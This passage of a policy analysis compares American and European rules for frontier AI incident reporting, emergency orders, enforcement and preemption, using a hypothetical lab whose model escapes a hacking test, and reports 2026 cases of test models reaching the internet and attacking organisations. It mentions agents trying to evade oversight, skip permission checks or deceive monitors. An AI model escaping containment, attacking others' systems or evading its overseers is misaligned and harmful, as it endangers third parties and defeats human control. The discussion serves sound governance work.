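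A report with little detail is hard to triage. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use, according to Counsel Stack. Tarn could meet all four requirements in a paragraph without explaining how the model got out. Tarn may amend the report later but doesn't have to, and LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

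The federal bill starts from a similar list but lets the Under Secretary add to it by regulation. The additions could include the cause, the organisations affected and the steps taken to contain the model. A developer rarely knows the cause after three days, so a good regulation would ask for a brief first notice and a fuller account later. The EU's Code of Practice already works this way. Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

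The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review reports from the public. The bill's closest equivalent to an investigation is an extra IVO assessment, which the Under Secretary could order for a very large developer after a critical safety incident. This has an obvious weakness if the verifier sent to Tarn also approved its test environment in March, because an honest account of the escape might include the verifier's own mistake. The Under Secretary should send a different firm, since the bill doesn't let officials subpoena engineers or logs themselves.

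LawAI would give Cal OES much stronger powers. The office could compel records and testimony, order a developer to answer specific questions, examine the systems involved with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would also have to preserve evidence for five years. This may be important because a company could otherwise easily overwrite activity logs in the normal course of business before an investigator asks for them.

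Officials also need permission to share information. In California, Cal OES and the attorney general can share incident reports with other state bodies and the federal government, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI thinks the law only arguably lets them share reports with other states. It recommends confidential alerts to exposed developers and anonymous findings for the public. The AI Act allows European officials to share information with American counterparts, which could matter when the victim is in one jurisdiction and the developer in another.

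The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident reports to staff with "a specific need to know". It has no express provision for warning other developers, who could use the information. It expressly exempts IVO assessments from the Freedom of Information Act but not incident reports, although the general exemption for confidential business information would probably protect much of what the reports contain.

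Yearly totals of incidents are of little use for learning. An engineer who read that there were "three losses of control, two during internal use" would learn nothing about how to prevent the next one. If the totals included more detail, readers could probably guess the company, because there are about five frontier developers. Anonymous accounts of causes, published a few months after each incident, would be more useful, even if readers sometimes guessed the company correctly.

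### How aviation handles incidents

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

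The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that crash. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and others have sent it more than two million confidential reports. NASA runs the system but can't suspend anyone's licence. Its analysts remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

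The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates aviation accidents and can subpoena witnesses and records. It determines the probable cause, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or write a regulation. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so airlines have less reason to resist its conclusions. Victims can still sue using other evidence.

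The division works because NASA, which has no penalties to impose, can keep a promise of confidentiality, while the safety board can insist on answers because its job is to find causes. An American AI regime could copy this fairly directly. NIST or a university could take confidential reports of near misses, a small independent board could investigate the worst incidents, and the Under Secretary could keep the power to enforce.

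Removing names from incident reports may protect people less in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake is one of hundreds of thousands, but an engineer who describes a model's escape at a frontier laboratory may be one of twenty people who knew about it, so her employer might still be able to identify her. A confidential AI channel would need stronger legal protection for reporters, and it might have to hold back some reports until it could combine them with others.

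An AI incident investigator would be harder to stop if it had its own statute, full-time staff and power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation, and it drew its members from government and industry, so it had to manage conflicts of interest. It still found in 2024 that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. But the board existed under an executive order, so a new administration could end it without asking Congress. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

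The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarised in November may change how the bill handles incidents. Its full text would need to clarify several points that the July wording leaves open, including what "loss of control" means and whether officials can question witnesses or warn other companies.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Which events count as near misses depends on what harm the law requires for an incident. The attack on Hugging Face may have been only a near miss under California's SB 53, because nobody was injured, but it would have been an incident under the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. A separate duty to report near misses would therefore add much more to SB 53 than to the FRONTIER Act.

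Near misses are valuable because disasters are too rare to learn from. If one escape in 500 led to a catastrophe, an official who counted only catastrophes would on average wait through 500 escapes to see the first one, too late to prevent it. The escapes themselves could show much sooner which controls tend to fail.

LawAI would have California developers report near misses and anything else they think bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. It prefers to define the main categories by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and to rely on the developer's opinion only for the broad final category. This avoids penalising a company for a reasonable mistake about a vague standard, but a company that considers few events material will have to report little under that category.

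The most detailed near-miss rule is in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The Secretary of Commerce would use capability or other thresholds to choose which developers and models the bill covers. Developers would have seven days to report, or less if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. They would have to report some dangerous capabilities as well as events, so Tarn's virology result might qualify before anyone had misused the model.

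Moran's near-miss clause covers cases in which a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. Suppose a user gets past Tarn's filters and gets real help with a virus, then gives up because he can't afford a freezer. Tarn would have to report that. If Tarn's last working filter had instead stopped him after five others failed, Tarn wouldn't have to report it, at least under this clause. The clause therefore excludes the many cases in which safeguards work as planned, but also the narrow escapes that show a safeguard is close to failing. The rule could add cases in which only one layer of protection held.

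The bill would probably require a report on Tarn-6's escape, even though nobody was harmed, because it covers behaviour that suggests a model is trying to gain unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to bring out, if the model isn't in ordinary use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in ordinary use. Tarn designed its test to bring out hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it, so the exemption shouldn't apply.

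### Too many reports, or too few

The same clause on behaviour could produce a flood. It covers attempts to evade oversight or get around safeguards, and it sets no minimum for how serious an attempt must be. Suppose each of five developers runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and one session in a million includes such an attempt:

5 × 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 365 = 18,250 reports a year

Ten analysts who each studied two reports a day would get through 4,400 in 220 working days, about a quarter of the total. An important report could go unread among thousands about coding agents trying to skip permission checks. Under LawAI's proposal for California, developers would report every time a model got around their controls. This would create a milder version of the same problem, because developers would not have to report failed attempts.

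Under Moran's bill, the Secretary must limit duplication and undue burden. The Secretary could do so by letting developers report routine attempts as monthly counts, with a few examples, and requiring individual reports only when a model reached an outside system, deceived its monitors or came close to causing serious harm. Officials could still use the counts to spot changes that need investigation, such as a tripling of attempts per million sessions after a new release.

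Under-reporting is harder to solve because a developer often gains by keeping quiet. Suppose an escape would cost Tarn $20 million in penalties if officials learned of it, and there is a 10% chance that they would learn of it without a report. Reporting costs $20 million for certain. Silence has an expected cost of $2 million, plus a tenth of whatever the law adds for concealment. The extra penalty would have to exceed $180 million before reporting became the cheaper choice:

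0.1 × ($20 million + $180 million) = $20 million

A regulator can encourage developers to report incidents by raising the chance of discovery, increasing the penalty for concealment or reducing the downsides of reporting. Moran's bill relies heavily on the last of these. Courts and agencies couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and governments couldn't use the information in it to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. They could still act to prevent a danger to the public, check compliance with the reporting duty and hold the developer liable using evidence they had obtained independently.

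This protection is wider than aviation's. If Tarn deliberately switched off its containment system to save time and then reported the escape promptly, its lawyers could argue that any later case relied on the report. Prosecutors would have to show they learned each fact another way, which is difficult when almost all the evidence starts inside the company. A narrower rule, closer to the FAA's, would protect prompt reports of honest mistakes and near misses but not deliberate breaches or events that caused serious harm. The EU's Code offers much less protection, providing that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

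Along with its protection, Moran's bill would let the Secretary demand records, take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas to check whether a developer had complied with the reporting duty. Officials could use these powers to look for incidents that Tarn had hidden. It is less clear whether they could use them to find the cause of an incident that Tarn had properly reported, because the bill ties the subpoenas to compliance.

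The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would make reporting voluntary. NIST and CISA would take confidential reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers, then put anonymous accounts in a public database. An event would qualify if it materially increased the risk that an AI system would endanger life, health, property or the environment, even if it hurt no one. NIST would identify the causes, link reports about the same incident and consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

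Of the three federal bills' designs, the voluntary NIST database is the best for learning from incidents, since NIST has no power to punish developers and the database would cover causes as well as totals. It would be poor at uncovering incidents that developers wanted to hide. A combined system could require developers to report a short list of events to the Under Secretary and let them report the rest to NIST voluntarily.

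Reports from outsiders would also help officials notice what developers leave out. Marl could describe the intrusion to NIST under Warner's bill, or to the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, whether or not Tarn did. An auditor could also compare Tarn's internal list of incidents with the reports it filed. The FRONTIER Act would require the framework she audits to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would have to read the public's reports to benefit from them, and the July text makes that review optional.

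## Who can order a developer to change course, and at which level of government?

Suppose the Under Secretary's staff study the report on Tarn-6 and decide that Tarn's test environment is still unsafe. Tarn disagrees and plans another hacking test for Friday. If no official can make Tarn wait, the staff can only publish their concerns and hope customers or investors pressure the company. But Tarn-6 has no customers, and Tarn's investors may want the test to go ahead.

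The other five jobs depend on this one. An evaluator can find a dangerous ability and an auditor can find missing filters, but if nobody has the authority to act on those findings, they change the developer's behaviour only by embarrassing the company. A company that expects no consequences also has less reason to answer the auditor's questions carefully.

### From a fine to a suspension

A regulator with full powers could start by publishing its findings and fining the developer for past breaches. It could order the developer to correct a specific fault, for instance by requiring a second engineer to approve turning off a filter. It could also keep a model from the public or from certain customers. The most intrusive power is to suspend development or internal use, which would stop Friday's test.

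| Power | European Commission (AI Act) | Federal government (FRONTIER Act, July text) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Order a correction | Yes; ignoring the Commission's request can bring a fine | Court injunction to comply with the Act | None in the act |
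| Restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | Emergency order | None in the act |
| Suspend development or internal use | No express power | Emergency order | None in the act |

A daily fine works only if it costs the company more than stopping would. If Tarn-5 earns $1.5 billion a year, or about $4.1 million a day, Tarn could pay $1 million a day for an ordinary violation and still make money, but not $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with sales of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could afford even the $10 million fine. The Commission could fine that company at most $600 million, or 11 days' sales.

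For the largest developers, court orders and personal liability therefore matter more than fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would have to order compliance once the Attorney General showed that someone had broken an emergency order or was about to. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

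The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so read literally, a model could qualify because the risk exists today, even if any disaster is years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. The sponsors should clarify the definition, because it determines whether the power to stop dangerous models is limited to emergencies.

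The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Tarn would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. Nothing requires the Secretary to publish methods, and without them the finding would not need that assessment.

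Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Tarn on June 5. The deadlines would run as follows:

- Tarn has until June 15 to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by July 15.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on July 20.
- If the Secretary issues a final order on July 17, it lapses after 90 days, on October 15, unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

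At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and Tarn could see all the information the Secretary relied on. This is less protection than it sounds, because the bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the Secretary who issued the order would decide the case or choose the hearing officer.

Tarn could go to the federal district court in Washington only after the final order, 42 days after it had to stop work. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and Tarn could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. But if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on July 20 without issuing a final one, a court could review it only on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but one unreviewed 45-day suspension could still delay a launch until after a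 rival's.

There is a case for keeping judges out at first, because a disaster could happen while a court paused an order to study the evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would instead make the government prove the danger to a court before blocking a model. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act at once but give the developer a court hearing within about ten days, limited to whether the government had any serious evidence.

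The order can be narrow. The Secretary could let Tarn keep running Tarn-6 on machines with no internet connection, or bar only certain users. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once Tarn meets them. The order also covers modified versions of Tarn-6 and any later model that Tarn trains largely on its outputs, so Tarn couldn't avoid the order by distilling Tarn-6 into a smaller model.

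An emergency order can do little about copies of a model that have already left the company. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, but not a thief who took the weights of Tarn-5 months earlier. Suspending Tarn's own service might leave the thief with the only working copy. This is a good reason to act on weak security before a theft.

### How a warning reaches the Secretary

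Only IVOs would have to warn the Secretary. If an IVO determined that a very large developer's model fell short of the bill's standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. Because the deadline runs from that determination, an IVO with a strong suspicion could keep investigating for weeks without breaking the rule.

The emergency power covers frontier developers of every size, but only very large ones need an IVO. At a middle-tier developer, the outsider most likely to see the danger is the compliance auditor, who has no duty to tell any official. The developer can impose confidentiality requirements that might prevent the auditor from telling one. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to send the government a redacted copy. Developers in the lowest tier have no auditor.

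Incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but has no express duty or deadline to pass them on. This would matter if the Under Secretary's staff were overwhelmed or the job were vacant, as CAISI's top post has been, but it would hardly matter in a well-run department, since the two officials work in the same building. Congress could extend the 72-hour duty to compliance auditors and the Under Secretary, and specify that no confidentiality agreement overrides it.

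Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, which limits how governments can use information developers give the centre, could also obstruct emergency orders. If both bills passed, Tarn might argue that the Secretary couldn't base an emergency order on anything Tarn had told CAISI. Adding one sentence to exempt emergency orders would prevent that argument.

### Ordering a correction before there is an emergency

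Most problems that verifiers find will be serious but not emergencies. If Tarn breaks its own framework by switching off filters, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. If the framework itself is too weak, Tarn can reject its IVO's advice, and the July text gives no official a clear power to overrule Tarn. Officials who have only a drastic power tend to use it too late or stretch it, and the Secretary would have to either wait or describe an ordinary weakness as an imminent catastrophe.

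A power to order corrections would fill this gap, and the revised bill that Trahan outlined in November is the natural place for it. An official could adopt an IVO's recommendation, give Tarn 30 days to carry it out or propose something equally effective, and fine Tarn if it did neither. The official should have to choose which recommendations to enforce. Otherwise an IVO that protected itself by recommending 200 corrections could in effect impose all of them on Tarn. The standard of proof could be lower than for a suspension because a mistaken order would harm the developer much less than a mistaken suspension.

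### A restriction under existing law

The federal government has already restricted frontier models without following any of this procedure. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter telling it to keep two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12 in response, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). A senior official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

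This was an export control, and it took a product with users around the world off the market for 18 days. The government can evidently act quickly. The FRONTIER Act would add a right to a hearing, a requirement to publish final orders and a duty to send Congress each order within three days.

The bill would also make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders, but the clause applies only when that risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. A Secretary who cited foreign access to sensitive technology could argue that the clause didn't apply. The developer could sue, and a judge would have to determine the government's real motive. The clause also means that if the Secretary refused to act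 on a well-founded warning of catastrophic risk, no other federal official could restrict the model on that ground.

### The European Commission's first cases

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models and ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. A developer also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web.

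These powers cover more situations than the American emergency order, because the Commission can ask for a correction well before a catastrophe is imminent. But the AI Act sets no timetable comparable to the FRONTIER Act's. According to The Next Web, the unit that enforces the AI Act had only 36 people when its powers began. Before August, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June.

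The summer's incidents are the first test. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31 (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). In October it sent both companies formal requests for information, asking, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. It is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. Anthropic's case concerns a Claude model that reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

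Whether the Act covers these events is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers raised this objection in October. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing is meant for planned trials, and nobody planned for these models to attack real companies.

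However, Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from its development as well as its sale or use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also depends on what happens to a model, regardless of the work's purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers may fall under the Act, even though they consider their work research.

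As with the duty to report incidents, the Commission's case is strongest where a model already on the European market was involved and weakest for a model the company never meant to sell. If the Commission loses on the unsold models, European law will barely cover internal use, where this summer's escapes began. If it wins, developers will have to answer for their test environments in Europe, which seems right for tests that can damage other people's systems.

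Trade politics could also affect the outcome. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, so the Commission may prefer to avoid a fine. Under the Act, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. Binding commitments on how OpenAI and Anthropic isolate their tests might improve safety more than a fine equal to a few days' sales.

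### State attorneys general

States enforce these laws by suing developers after a violation. SB 53 ties the penalty to how serious the violation is, but does not specify whether a breach that lasts 100 days or affects 20 customers counts as one violation or many. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for a repeat violation. None of these penalties would worry a company with billions in revenue, although the publicity and the documents disclosed in a lawsuit might.

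State attorneys general have experienced litigators and the power to demand documents, but no staff who test frontier models. They are better placed to prove that Tarn lied about its filters than to judge whether the filters were good enough. To stop a practice, an attorney general might use general consumer protection law, which often allows injunctions.

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in sue for federal penalties and injunctions, but not enforce an emergency order. Once the US Attorney General had sued a developer over a violation, states could not sue the same developer over that violation, and any state case already under way would have to pause. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to Tarn could file a weak case and settle it cheaply, which might end the state's case too. Requiring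 a judge to review such settlements would reduce that risk.

### One national rule or a federal minimum?

Developers sell the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote in that state. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. A national regulator can also use classified information and negotiate with foreign governments. The case for a single authority is strongest for emergency orders, because the business would be unworkable if fifty officials could each halt a training run.

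The argument for a federal minimum, which would let states go further, is that the federal system may be weak. States have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has not, and CAISI's decline during 2026 shows how quickly federal capacity can shrink. If a future Under Secretary wrote weak rules or ignored violations, stricter state laws would still apply.

Car emissions law offers a model for limiting the patchwork of state rules. Under the Clean Air Act, California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter standards than the national ones. Other states can adopt either set but can't write their own, so manufacturers face at most two. However, the arrangement depends on continued federal support, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel several of California's permissions.

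The June discussion draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill preempts state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, but the preemption never expires. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still calls the preemption controversial.

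The July clause stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but California could argue that the duties in SB 53 aren't new because they took effect before the federal law. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover SB 53, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists it among the clause's targets, but a court would start with the words of the statute.

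The clause also applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's own duties begin at 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help make a virus, the federal bill wouldn't require its developer to report an incident, and no state could require it either.

The clause also has no delayed starting date, so state duties would end on the day the bill became law. The federal framework duty would begin up to a year later, and the system for receiving incident reports could take 180 days to set up. In the meantime, Tarn might have no enforceable duty anywhere in the United States to follow a framework or report an incident.

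States could still protect children, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably fall outside the three subjects. A state law that forbids releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk probably does too, on a literal reading. But it would be odd if Congress displaced California's disclosure rules and left states free to ban models outright, and developers would certainly challenge such a ban.

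A better clause would displace each state duty only when its federal counterpart was working, and only for developers that the federal duty covered. This would give companies a single set of rules without leaving any period or group of developers uncovered. It is less clear whether states should then be free to go further, but there is good reason to let them until the federal office has licensed verifiers and brought its first cases.

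### Duplicate duties and conflicting orders

Until Congress acts, a developer has to satisfy California, New York, Illinois and the EU separately. Much of this duplication is only paperwork, because the state laws are similar enough that one well-written framework can meet them all. Incident reports are a bigger burden, because the engineers still trying to contain an incident also have to explain it to several offices with different definitions and deadlines.

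Governments can reduce this burden without giving up their powers. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict as California's. The EU and the states could agree on a shared form that a developer would file once, with extra questions where their laws differ. Each authority would still decide how to respond to the incident.

Conflicting orders are a harder problem. Suppose Washington orders Tarn to keep foreign nationals away from a model, as it ordered Anthropic in June, while the AI Office is evaluating that model. Read literally, the order would cover the AI Office's evaluators. Tarn would have to choose between criminal charges in the United States and a fine in Europe. Exempting the staff of allied regulators, with security conditions, would avoid this conflict.

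Overlap can also help, because one regulator may act when another hesitates. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU's aviation regulator followed on March 12. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until March 13. This is only one case and proves little, but a regulator that has approved a product, or whose government wants the manufacturer to succeed, may be slow to admit a mistake.

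### What international bodies could do

No international body grounded the 737 MAX. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it leaves grounding planes to those governments. An AI body could take a similar role fairly soon. It could agree on common definitions of incidents, run a channel for urgent warnings between regulators and check whether each country's regulator has the staff and powers to do its job. If such a channel had existed in 2026, another government might have told Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal.

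Countries could also share the work of testing. The AI testing bodies of nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024 and have run joint exercises. If they agreed on methods, a regulator in a small country could rely on a British virology test instead of repeating it. Countries would probably not share their most sensitive results, especially in cyber and nuclear work.

Inspection is much more ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but only under agreements that governments have signed. If it finds a breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council but can't shut the plant. Model weights would also be harder to track than nuclear material, which inspectors can count and weigh, because a thief can copy the weights onto a few hard drives. An AI inspectorate would need tools for tracking computing power that don't yet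 work well enough, and the United States and China would both have to let foreign inspectors into their companies' data centres.

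## How do the main proposals divide the jobs?

Some of the proposals in Washington would have government testers examine Tarn-6 before Tarn's staff could use it in their work. OpenAI's proposal would not require any official to test the model, because Tarn never meant to release it. The table compares two laws in force and the FRONTIER Act with three plans from outside government. OpenAI released its blueprint on June 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, and ARI published its plan in August.

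| Job | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | ARI | OpenAI | Anthropic (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define who is covered | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | EU legislators; Commission can amend the threshold and designate models | Congress; Under Secretary can raise thresholds | Congress; regulator adjusts the compute threshold | Congress; no threshold proposed | Congress; an agency reviews the criteria yearly |
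| Evaluate models | Developer | Developer and outside evaluators; AI Office if it has doubts | Developer; IVO for very large developers | Developer and government | Developer; CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | Developer and an independent evaluator |
| Set the safety standard | Developer | Developer; AI Office can object | Under Secretary sets minimum contents; IVO judges adequacy for very large developers | Regulator | Developer; CAISI can recommend changes | Developer; evaluator publishes its opinion |
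| Check compliance | Nobody routinely | AI Office | Auditor hired by the developer | Government, later with accredited verifiers | Auditor hired by the developer | Developer certifies its own compliance yearly |
| Receive incident reports | Cal OES | AI Office | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Regulator | Not named | An agency, not named |
| Act on findings | State attorney general | Commission | Secretary of Commerce in emergencies; attorneys general | Regulator; a court must extend emergency orders | Not named; CAISI can't block a release | An agency, perhaps only through a court |

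Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version no longer displaces stronger state laws. This addresses an objection from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the June draft behind the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its preemption. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards. It has also lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte, for now. He hasn't formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

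### ARI: government examiners first

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator write minimum standards and examine every covered developer against them. ARI's reason is that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own voluntary safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped it.

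The plan covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which would avoid most of the FRONTIER Act's duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* is a fictional account of how the plan would work at a company called Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently in Unicorn's offices, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. They can read internal test results and records of who raised which concern, but they don't sit in on product decisions. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version without safeguards.

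They find that the model is above Unicorn's own threshold for hacking ability, although Unicorn's tests had put it just below. Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy and can't use the model while carrying it out. When the regulator next revises its standards, it requires every developer to meet a minimum testing method, which Unicorn already does.

This schedule might not have prevented Tarn-6's escape, which happened during the company's own testing and possibly before the 45 days would have begun. The resident examiners would have had a better chance of preventing it if one of them had asked to see the test environment.

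ARI also wants developers to report how much of their AI research they have handed over to AI, because it worries that automated research could advance faster than any regulator can update its rules. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter, and within four business days of a major change. Suppose Tarn's AI agents write 40,000 changes to its research code each week and engineers review 2,000 of them, or 5%. If the agents start writing 160,000 and the engineers still review 2,000, the filing would show the rate falling to 1.25%, even if no model had yet done anything wrong.

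In an emergency, officials could halt a developer's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. This would protect the developer much sooner than the FRONTIER Act, under which Tarn waited 42 days to see a judge. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The best reply to ARI is the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of licensed private verifiers. It argues that paying CAISI to run the tests isn't enough "because the tests don't exist yet", and that somebody has to develop the science quickly. ARI's story avoids this problem by giving the government testers better tools than Unicorn has. Competing private verifiers may well invent tests faster than an agency, but they don't have them yet either, and under the FRONTIER Act they would depend on developers'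 fees while creating them.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the story's scheme, and twelve resident teams would need 120 to 144 people. Assuming 132 people at $300,000 each, the teams would cost about $40 million a year, excluding the laboratory specialists. That is four times the budget the Associated Press reported for CAISI. Resident teams for today's five or so developers would cost about $16 million a year.

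Examiners also have to insist that the problems they find get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

### OpenAI: state rules made national

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". It argues that California, New York and Illinois have worked out the core of a good frontier law, so Congress should adopt that core nationally and displace state laws on the same risks. Developers would keep writing their own frameworks, and large ones would hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would also make CAISI much stronger, and CAISI would test the most capable models before release but couldn't block their release.

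CAISI would also certify private assessors to periodically examine what a test at release can miss, including powerful models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI argues that this is needed because policymakers may have to make decisions about the pace of AI development and currently don't have enough information to make them.

Federal agencies would also refuse frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. This could influence developers without a new regulator, because government contracts are valuable. As worded, however, the rule requires only that a system be evaluated, so one that did badly might still qualify.

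Khan objects most strongly to the order of events. Congress could displace state laws in a day, but the tests, definitions and certified assessors meant to replace them would take years to build. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, and would have Congress displace state laws once the federal framework is "in place". That could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that the framework is working. Specifying the second meaning in the statute would largely resolve Khan's objection.

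She also finds that the blueprint doesn't define important terms, including "severe risk", which determines what developers must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and who is liable. She compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, officials still hadn't settled what companies must report. A developer would also write its own framework and transparency report and decide what to redact, and the yearly audit wouldn't test whether the redactions were justified.

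Another gap in the blueprint's incident rule is that it covers only incidents "involving deployed models" and unauthorised access to weights. Unless "deployed" includes internal use and testing, the rule might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face that came a month later.

### Anthropic's framework and the bill that followed

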